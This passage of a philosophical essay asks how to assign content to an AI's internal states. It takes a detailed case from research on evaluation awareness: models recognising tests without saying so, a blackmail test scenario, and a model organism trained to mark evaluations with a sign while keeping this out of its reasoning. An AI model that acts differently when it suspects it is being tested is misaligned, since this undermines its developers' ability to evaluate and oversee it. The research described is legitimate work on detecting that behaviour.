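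When a model writes the sentence in reply to a user, the conversation may supply a reason of the same kind, but a decoded sentence has no such conversation. Feng and colleagues chose the formula LivesIn for their method, so whatever meaning it has comes from how they use it. That usage is part of the label's history and not the vehicle's, because the vehicle was in the model before anyone labelled it.

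## Content assigned by the best interpretation

Theories based on causes, training or use mostly explain the content of one internal state at a time. Interpretationism holds that a system has the beliefs and desires assigned to it by the best interpretation of the whole system. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. An interpreter has to work out both together, since someone who walks to the refrigerator may want milk and believe there is milk in it, or want juice and believe there is juice in it.

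Nobody has to carry out the interpretation. Lewis uses Karl's all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question of what determines Karl's attitudes.

### What the interpreter may know

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language and hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits this evidence, but so does "undetached part of a rabbit", because one is present whenever the other is. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and either hypothesis can be made to fit the answer by changing that translation. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the general lesson is that there is no unique, correct way to determine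 meanings and beliefs.

Donald Davidson also restricted the interpreter to behaviour. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), he argued that the evidence cannot include detailed information about a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so a theory has to assign meanings and beliefs together. Suppose Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it when it is not. An interpreter will take the sentence to mean that it is raining, which assumes that Kurt is usually right about the weather. Without this assumption, known as the principle of charity, the interpreter could equally conclude that the sentence means that it is dry and that Kurt is always wrong.

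Lewis's interpreter works from the physical facts about Karl, not just his behaviour. These include his history, the light and sound that reach him, the state of every part of his body, and what he would do in other circumstances. Chalmers calls this physical interpretation, contrasts it with Davidson's behavioural interpretation, and calls his own project computational interpretation.

But Lewis's six principles use few of these facts directly. His principle of charity requires Karl to believe and want roughly what we would have believed and wanted with his evidence and training. His rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for his movements. The other four concern Karl's language. For example, his beliefs must be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. None of the six concerns what happens in Karl's head between the evidence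 and the movement.

Internal states matter more in Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). He now looks for a scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states in the same way for everyone of Karl's kind, at all times and in merely possible circumstances. He compares Karl to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state means that register 17 contains the number 6099241494. A faulty calculator in this state still has that number in the register, even if the fault prevents the state from having its usual effects.

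Such a scheme restricts what an interpreter can say about a network. If a pattern of activations counts as a high estimate of the chance of winning in one chess position, it has to count as one in every other position. However, it is unclear what kind a network belongs to. A copy given further training might belong with the original or might need its own scheme, and Lewis accepts that such unclear cases can leave attitudes indeterminate.

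Full access to weights and activations lets researchers run a network repeatedly from the same starting point, read its intermediate results and change them one at a time, which nobody can do with a person such as Kurt. Chalmers thinks this gives researchers an advantage in interpreting AI systems. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that internal states are not directly relevant for a strict interpretationist. On that view, activations are useful only because they help to predict behaviour. Suppose two programs make the same move in every possible chess position, but one calculates ahead and the other looks the position up in a huge table. Davidson would have to attribute the same attitudes to both, whereas Lewis could treat them as different kinds whose states have different causal roles.

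### A chess program with two possible goals

Suppose a strong chess program has just moved its queen to f8. On one interpretation, it wants to win and believes that Qf8 gives it the best chance. On another, it wants to produce the move a winner would make and believes that a winner would play Qf8. On either interpretation, it has a good reason for the move.

The goals of winning and imitating winners can call for different moves. Suppose Qf8 wins 90% of the time but only 20% of winners would play it, while another move wins 70% of the time and 70% of winners would play it. A program that knows these figures plays Qf8 if it wants to win and the other move if it wants to imitate winners. But someone who sees only the moves can attribute either goal to the program by adjusting the beliefs they attribute to it. If the program plays Qf8, perhaps it wants to imitate winners and is mistaken about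 what they play.

This kind of trade-off is always possible if the value of a result may depend on the circumstances. Suppose the program can set a trap, which wins if the opponent misses it and loses otherwise, or play a safe move, which leads to a draw. Let a win count as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the program gives a credence of 0.2 to the opponent's missing the trap, the expected values are:

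trap: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

safe move: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5

A rival interpreter sets the credence at 0.8 instead. To compensate, she divides the value of every result by 4 if the opponent is one who would miss the trap, and multiplies it by 4 if the opponent is one who would see it:

trap: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2

safe move: 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5

The totals are the same, so both interpretations make the safe move rational. Lewis's principle of charity counts against the second, because it is hard to see why anyone would value a draw sixteen times less against a careless opponent.

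Charity is less helpful in deciding whether the program's goal is to win or to imitate winners. Most people in its place would want to win. But if the program is a language model trained on printed records of games, an interpreter following Lewis's principle must also consider the effect of that training, which might well produce a goal of continuing the record.

Some evidence about the program's internal states could help, but not all of it would. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves without describing the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes then classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers changed the activations for a square from black to white, the network produced moves that suited a white piece there. A similar result for the chess program would show that it represents the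 position, but would not favour either goal, because a program needs to represent the position both to win and to work out what a winner would play.

The table applies the same reasoning to other possible findings.

| Finding | Goal it favours |
|---|---|
| **A probe recovers the position of every piece** | Neither |
| **A state is active for strong moves that winners also tend to play** | Neither |
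| **The program calculates several moves ahead** | Neither by itself, since it may be working out what a winner would do |
| **Raising only the estimated chance of winning with a move makes the program play it** | Winning |
| **Raising only the estimate of how often winners play a move makes the program play it** | Imitating winners |

The last two findings depend on researchers having already identified the two estimates. A strict interpretationist will reply that the labels "chance of winning" and "how often winners play it" are part of the interpretation and need the same defence as the goal. This circularity is not vicious, because a set of labels that makes sense of hundreds of interventions has much more support than one that fits a single move. But the interventions test the labels and the goal together.

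They also fail if a winner is by definition a player who always chooses the move with the best chance of winning. The estimate of that chance would then also be the estimate of what a winner would play, so researchers could not change one without changing the other. The two goals might still lead to different behaviour outside the game. A program with access to the file that stores the board might edit the file if its goal were to win, but not if its goal were only to produce a winner's move. If the program can only choose moves, this difference disappears too, and it is doubtful that there are two distinct goals.

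### Several logs for one system

The chess program illustrates the objection in *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* that a thought log may reflect the interpreter's choices. The abstract links this to safety, because whether a system is trustworthy seems to depend on its beliefs and desires. A log that describes a system as trustworthy might then be no more correct than one that describes it as untrustworthy. The only alternative the abstract offers to giving up interpretationism is to find constraints strict enough to select one set of attitudes.

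The argument establishes less than this for any actual system. The abstract relies on Quine and Davidson for the possibility of rival interpretations, but does not present two complete logs that fit the same network. It also says that even ideal rationality may leave attitudes undetermined, yet lists strict constraints of ideal rationality as one of the ways to resolve the indeterminacy.

Chalmers's 2025 paper does not assume interpretationism, so the other solution is available to it. His later notion of quasi-belief is more vulnerable to indeterminacy. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief as interpretationists define belief, but stipulates this definition rather than offering it as a theory of belief. If a system has no unique best interpretation, some of its quasi-beliefs are indeterminate by definition.

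Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought Quine's examples showed that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of their parts. He also accepted that attitudes may be indeterminate if no interpretation satisfies all the constraints and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could fit every constraint perfectly and still differ about beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not found all the constraints. He called this a credo, a statement of confidence rather than an argument.

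For language models, ties between imperfect interpretations are the more likely problem. Chalmers observes that a model's verdict on a question sometimes depends on the prompt, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still open whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires. Suppose one log describes a chess program as wanting to win and another describes it as imitating winners, and each correctly predicts 93 of 100 moves, but not the same 93. Lewis's credo does not imply that one of these imperfect logs must be better.

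### Stricter constraints and natural properties

*Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas 2023) compares two proposals about which interpretation of an agent is best. Robert Williams chooses the one on which the agent is most rational, and Timothy Williamson chooses the one on which the agent knows most. Siantonas prefers the interpretation that gives the agent the best dispositions to gain knowledge. For example, if a station's timetable boards are a better route to knowledge than conversations overheard among the staff, he thinks this counts in favour of interpreting a traveller as believing the boards and not the conversations, even if the boards are sometimes wrong.

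These proposals could help with the chess program. If it learned only by playing against itself, it has had plenty of opportunity to learn which moves win but none to learn what human winners play, so any beliefs about human winners that we attributed to it would be poorly founded. A program trained on grandmasters' games is a harder case, because it could have learned about both. If maximising rationality, knowledge and dispositions to know favour different logs, the choice of log still depends on which of these the interpreter chooses to maximise.

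Lewis added a different constraint in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them are genuinely similar. He argued that we should prefer interpretations whose contents involve these properties. This excludes artificial rivals that fit all the behaviour so far. For example, Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things first examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Similarly, everything the chess program has done may fit the goal of winning until 2040 and losing from then on, but that goal is much less natural than winning.

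The naturalness constraint helps less in choosing between rivals that people take seriously. Lewis ranked less natural properties roughly by how complicated their definitions are in terms of perfectly natural ones. "The move a winner would make" is slightly more complicated than "winning", since its definition mentions winners. Being green by nature and being green on the surface seem about equally natural, so the constraint does not decide between them. A network may also have learned categories that are useful for predicting text but look artificial to people, and an interpretation that strongly favors natural contents would then misdescribe the network.

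Another reply is to accept the remaining indeterminacy and report it. If several schemes are equally good for Karl, Lewis suggests that we can ascribe either only the attitudes on which they agree or all the attitudes that any of them assigns. Under the first option, the chess program's log would keep "I move Qf8" but omit the goal behind it. Under the second, the log would include both goals, which is more informative as long as they are labeled as alternatives.

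Davidson thought indeterminacy no more troubling than the choice between temperature scales, since 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The comparison holds if one log can be translated into the other by a rule that preserves its predictions, as with the two ways of valuing the trap, but not if one program would edit the file and the other would not.

### Missing evidence, missing facts and missing occasions

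When researchers cannot decide between two contents, they may lack evidence. For example, they may have watched the chess program only in ordinary games, where the best move is usually also the one winners play. An intervention could then settle the matter. The claim that no fact settles it is much stronger, since it implies that even someone who knew all the physical facts would find two equally good interpretations.

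Occasion-sensitivity is different again. For contextualists, Pia's sentence "The leaves are green" has a definite truth condition on each occasion. Let *F* be all the facts about a system apart from the occasion, and let *B*(*F*) be the set of interpretations that fit those facts best:

Missing evidence: *B*(*F*) has one member, but researchers do not know enough of *F* to identify it.

No fact decides: *B*(*F*) has at least two members.

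Occasion-sensitivity: for each occasion *o*, *B*(*F*, *o*) has one member, but it is not the same for every *o*.

Someone who leaves out *o* will find several candidates and may wrongly conclude that no fact decides between them. For example, suppose a program has the goal "I win this game", and its opponent runs out of time when the program's position is hopeless. The tournament organiser would count this as a win, but an engineer measuring how often a new opening leads to a win might not. Once we know whose question we are answering, there may be nothing left to dispute.

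This suggests testing whether people agree once someone specifies the purpose. If they do, the problem was a missing occasion, and the log needs an entry for it. If they still disagree, either evidence or a deciding fact is missing. The example of Pia's leaves gives a mixed result, because Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz's participants were split over her claim even though they knew about the chemistry study. A content can depend on the occasion and still be partly indeterminate once the occasion is fixed.

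Lewis's framework has no obvious place for the user's purpose. He interprets Karl from facts about Karl's body, its history and whatever reaches it from outside. He therefore has to assign the same attitudes to two copies of a model if the photographer and the botanist type the same words into them. He would accept this, since he wants to specify only narrow content. In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre has heard of a pretty city called "Londres". Lewis's interpretation would include Pierre's belief about the city he knows by that name, but not the fact that the city is London. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's approach the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows. Applied to the two copies, it specifies the content they share and leaves the difference between the users' purposes to the context.

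### Whose purposes count

Daniel Dennett gives the interpreter's aims a larger role. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, which he calls taking the intentional stance. In one of his examples, the designer of a chess program says that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps predict the rival program's play, although no part of that program represents such a rule. If Dennett is right, a system can have an attitude without a vehicle for it, and a log made only by decoding vehicles would miss it.

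In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett also accepts that two interpreters may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is right. The two chess logs that each predict 93 moves would be an example.

Frances Egan distinguishes a system's mathematical content from what she calls a gloss. In her account of David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of visual processing computes a mathematical function of light intensities. Theorists add that it detects edges, because in our surroundings sudden changes in intensity usually come from the edges of things. The mathematical description would still apply in surroundings where they did not. The claim about edges is a gloss that connects the calculation to what the theorists want to explain.

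For a transformer, the equations for attention would be part of the mathematical description, and "represents green leaves" would be a gloss. A researcher explaining why a model usually sends botanists suitable leaves might gloss a direction as "green by nature", while one explaining its success with photographers might gloss the same direction as "green on the surface". Both explanations could be good, since painted leaves are rare.

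This makes it unclear which occasion matters. Suppose a model with a camera classifies some painted leaves as green and sends them to the botanist. For her purposes, the model represented the leaves wrongly. An engineer checking the camera may say that it represented them correctly, because the leaves did look green. The engineer's statement, "The model represented the leaves as green", is also made for a purpose. So a contextualist has to consider both the occasion on which the model used the representation and the occasion on which the engineer describes it.

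The engineer's purpose determines what is to be explained, but it does not change which leaves the model sends or how the model would respond to a request for leaves with chlorophyll. A gloss that conflicts with these facts is a bad explanation whatever the engineer wants to know. If only the engineer's purpose counted, a company could turn a model's mistake into a correct representation by asking a different question about it. That seems wrong, and Egan's view does not require it.

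In another of Dennett's examples, the occasion of use matters more. A vending machine built in the United States enters a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Panama's quarter-balboa coins have the same size and weight, so they produce the same state, which is a mistake in the United States. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, the state is correct for those coins and mistaken for American quarters, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Whether the state is a mistake depends on the people who use the machine, not on a physicist who comes to study it. A chatbot's use can change much more often than the vending machine's, because it may talk to a photographer and a botanist in the same minute, under instructions from a company whose purposes differ from theirs.

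## A worked case: a model said to represent "this is an evaluation"

Developers test chatbots to predict how they will behave after release. These tests mean little if the model recognises them, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in ordinary use. Models sometimes mention a test in their written reasoning, but they can also recognise one without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that suggest this. Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% compared with 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% compared with 11.0%).

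### Descriptions at fifty tokens

One of Anthropic's tests places Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated company to see whether it will blackmail an engineer called Kyle. The model learns that Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run it did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. But a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English and sometimes invents details, produced "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, treats this as a sign of unspoken awareness of being tested.

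To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding its commands to other software. They obtained a description of the activation at each token, and an automated grader decided whether the description showed evaluation awareness. They flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions did.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. Because one description in fifty is enough for a flag, even rare errors matter. If the grader wrongly accepts a description with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags a transcript is:

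1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

This is about 78% if *q* is 0.03, and about 5% if *q* is 0.001. Anthropic reports flags on fewer than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai transcripts, which implies that *q* is at most about 1 in 5,000 for everyday conversations. It could be higher for text that looks like a test, where the grader's task is harder.

The main difficulty was separating references to a test from descriptions of a task's format or subject. The grader accepted "this is a safety evaluation context" and rejected "Indian chemistry exam format". But it also accepted "Consistent with swebench task format" and a mention of "MMLU-style question conventions". SWE-bench and MMLU are benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, so these descriptions name a test, but they attribute a format to the text. The 97% agreement shows that the grader usually classifies descriptions as the researchers do, not that all the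 descriptions it accepts have the same content.

The method flagged 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It also flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The model never voiced suspicion in that test. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

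### Four candidate contents

When we sum up a flagged transcript by saying that the model represented "this is an evaluation", "this" could refer to the conversation, the wording of the text or the events it describes, and the content depends on which. The table gives four candidates. In each case on the right, only the candidate in that row is true.

| Candidate content | True if and only if | Case where only this is true |
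|---|---|---|
| **My developers are testing me** | The developers supply the input to find out how the model behaves | Developers replay a real customer's old request to a new model |
| **This text has the format of a benchmark** | The layout and wording are typical of benchmark problems | A student pastes in a multiple-choice history question to get help with it |
| **This scenario is invented** | The people and events in the text do not exist | A novelist asks for help with a chapter |
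| **Evaluations are the topic** | The text is about evaluations | An engineer asks how to design a test for another model |

Even "my developers are testing me" doesn't settle what counts as a test. Suppose Anthropic tries a new model on a small share of its real users for a week and scores the answers. An engineer who has to list every test before a full release will count this as one. A researcher who wants to know whether the model behaves well only when its actions have no real effects may not count it, because real people are acting on the answers. A contextualist would ask which purpose applies before judging whether the model's state was accurate.

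### What the three manipulations change

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no record of the model's beliefs to check the descriptions against, so they varied conditions that should make the model more or less confident that it was being tested.

They compared the 16 evaluations with real use, including some transcripts that Anthropic had marked as harmful or as attempts to get round the model's rules. Including these makes the comparison more demanding, because safety tests often contain similar requests. Rates in real use were low but not zero.

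They also steered the model with a vector. This vector was the difference between the activations for a prompt saying that the model is undergoing testing and those for a matched prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector to the model's activations raised the rate of flagged transcripts, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. One original was a multiple-choice chemistry question from the benchmark GPQA. In the new version, someone has just made a compound in the lab and wants help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the falls could be due to chance.

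| Manipulation | What changes | What it can separate | What it leaves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation against deployment** | The source of the transcript, and usually its format and subject too | Topic and invention from the other two | Testing and benchmark format |
| **Steering** | The activations, but not the prompt | None of the four | All four |
| **Edits for realism** | The wording and layout, though the prompt still belongs to a test | Invention from testing and format, if the edit adds invented people | Testing and benchmark format |

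Few benchmark problems are about evaluations, so the topic can't explain most of the flags, although the two Claude Code transcripts suggest that it is sometimes enough to trigger one. Made-up problems can't explain the flags on SWE-bench Verified, because its problems come from real software projects.

Steering is less informative because of how researchers make the vector. Donnelly and colleagues reprint a pair of prompts that Anthropic used for a later model, Opus 4.7. One describes an AI having a conversation with a user, and the other describes an AI being tested through a simulated conversation. The prompts differ in whether the AI is being tested, whether the conversation is invented, and what the topic is. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the vector at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so the verbalizer may have been describing only the added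 vector. The result is evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations, but not that the model had reached a conclusion about its situation.

The edited chemistry question adds an invented chemist, so a measure that tracked invention should have risen. But the edit would weaken both a belief about being in a test and a representation of the format. The edited question is still part of a test, so if the state's content is "my developers are testing me", a model that stops representing this after the edit has made a mistake, whereas if the content is "this text has the format of a benchmark", the model is right before and after the edit. The state can misrepresent on either reading, as Harding's criteria require.

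Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that autoencoders can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, because the measure moved as they predicted under all three manipulations, even where the model hardly ever mentioned a test. They claim only that the measure moves in the right direction. A rate of 20% does not mean the model has a credence of 0.2, and they call the rule about fifty tokens arbitrary. Their results are good evidence that the activations carry something that the model's words leave out and that varies with how test-like the situation is. But they don't favour "my developers are testing me" over "this text has the format of a benchmark", since we would expect the same results if the content were either one.

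In the blackmail test, the method unexpectedly flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss a short passage in a response of several thousand. But sampling can't explain why even the descriptions at tokens next to such a mention did not express awareness of a test.

### Varying the format and the purpose separately

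To separate a benchmark's format from its purpose, researchers need texts that have one without the other. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, assembled four kinds of prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two were ordinary benchmark questions and real user requests. For the third, another model rewrote suitable requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth kind, tests in a casual format, consisted of opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogues. The table shows how often two probes classified each kind as an evaluation.

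| | Benchmark questions | Opening lines from the dialogue benchmark | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe trained on benchmark questions and user requests** | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| **Probe trained on all four kinds** | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first row is what one would expect from a probe for format. Devbunova takes the second row to show that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. But an opening line of dialogue contains little evidence that it came from a test, so a perfect score on those lines is suspicious. The probe may have learned to recognise the collections the prompts came from. A researcher also gave the model all four kinds of prompt as part of an experiment, so "someone is testing me" was true every time.

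Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had open models classify the same prompts themselves. The best model had an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, close to guessing, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. When they compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models, only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Noise in the measures could explain some of this, but we would also expect this result if researchers were using one name for several contents.

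### A model trained to mark evaluations

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a model whose awareness of being evaluated an informed observer could read from its output. Such a model is called a model organism because researchers give it a property so they can study that property under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a series of models called X100, which add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep using the sign but stop discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning.

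They then varied how the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, described the model's situation. In every condition below, the prompt also said that the model belonged to the X100 series. The figures are the share of responses that contained §.

| | Nothing further | "Being evaluated" | "Deployed for a customer" | "Not being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple-choice questions (MMLU)** | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
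| **Harmful requests (HarmBench)** | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| **Real users' requests (WildChat)** | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| **Simulated companies (Agentic Misalignment)** | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The multiple-choice questions keep their format in every column, so the sign does not simply mark a benchmark format. It does not mark the topic either, because the statement that nobody is evaluating the model also mentions evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues say "deployed" has a weak effect because a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time. The sign should behave this way if it means "I am being evaluated" and the model treats format as evidence.

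Other results fit this reading less well. When the system prompt didn't mention evaluation, the trained model's use of § mostly tracked the prompt's format. Donnelly and colleagues had a language model label the original Qwen model's reasoning on the same prompts, with separate labels for "this looks like a test question" and "this user is testing me". The trained model wrote § 72.4% of the time when the original model had remarked that the prompt looked like a test question, compared with 16.5% otherwise. It wrote § 10.6% of the time when the original model had suspected the user of testing it, compared with 23.7% otherwise.

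The training may explain this. The invented documents list benchmark-style instructions and grading language among the signs of an evaluation. In the later training examples, § appeared with benchmark problems but not with real users' requests, so format and purpose mostly went together.

The near-total effect of "not being evaluated" is also odd for a belief, since a person given an exam question and told it was not an exam might stay suspicious. The model may be accepting what the prompt says for the sake of the conversation, which is a different attitude from believing it. So the training provides a visible label for something close to the belief, while most of the control over it comes from the system prompt. The system prompt has almost no such control in the simulated companies, the kind of setting in which Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail Kyle.

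Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to check three decoding methods they had built on the original model. They read activations from just before the model began to reason, and took the median AUROC over four sets of prompts. The best probe scored 0.661, the best version of the J-lens 0.717 and the best activation oracle 0.632. They did not test a natural language autoencoder.

One much higher score was misleading. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, a probe on the first token had an AUROC of 0.979, although the model had not yet processed the question. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

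### What to record beside the sentence

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends distinguishing between recognising an evaluation, saying so and acting on it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the first two don't always occur together. In six open models, a probe separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But its score for a prompt only weakly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no awareness, which left little variation to predict. In the models they steered, adding the probe's direction still made mentions of a test more common.

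That direction is the average difference across sixteen pairs of short prompts, which Donnelly and colleagues reprint. Some pairs contrast a real user with an evaluator, one contrasts a real-world query with a benchmark query, and another contrasts a real scenario with a fake one. The average therefore mixes whether the model is being tested with whether the query is in a benchmark format and whether the scenario is made up.

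These contents can have different effects on behaviour. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average, but it raised compliance by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B. A model may therefore become more cautious if it represents "I am being graded" and less cautious if it represents "this is invented".

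Nayan and colleagues also steered activations towards "evaluation" in one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This made harmful requests about 7.5 points more likely to succeed, and random vectors had no such effect. Mentioning a grader lowers compliance on average, so someone who logged both states as "this is an evaluation" could easily predict the wrong behaviour.

A more useful log entry would state the co-text, the contrast cases researchers have tried, and how the state affects the model's behaviour. The table sketches such entries for the trained Qwen model and Opus 4.6.

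| | Trained Qwen model on an MMLU question | Claude Opus 4.6 on a SWE-bench problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoded sentence** | "This is an evaluation", from the sign § | "Consistent with swebench task format" |
| **Co-text** | A multiple-choice question, after a statement that the model is an X100 | A programming problem in the benchmark's format, and the response so far |
| **Contrast cases** | § appears in 98.3% of responses after "deployed" and 0.1% after "not being evaluated" | Flags on fewer than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai transcripts |
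| **Effect on behaviour** | The model writes §, but its accuracy stays at about 88% whether or not the prompt denies an evaluation | Still to be tested by changing the state and comparing the code the model writes |
| **Contents still open** | A belief about being evaluated, or acceptance of what the prompt says | Benchmark format, or a test by the developers |

The entry for Opus 4.6 needs a closer contrast case before anyone reads it as "my developers are testing me". Researchers could present the same problem in the same format, but after a message from a programmer saying that the code is his own and that customers will be using the fix by evening. If the descriptions still mentioned SWE-bench but no longer mentioned an evaluation, the model would be distinguishing the format from the purpose. To test the effect on behaviour, researchers could edit "evaluation" out of a description, steer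 the model with the difference between the two versions, and see whether it still did only what the benchmark's automatic checks require.
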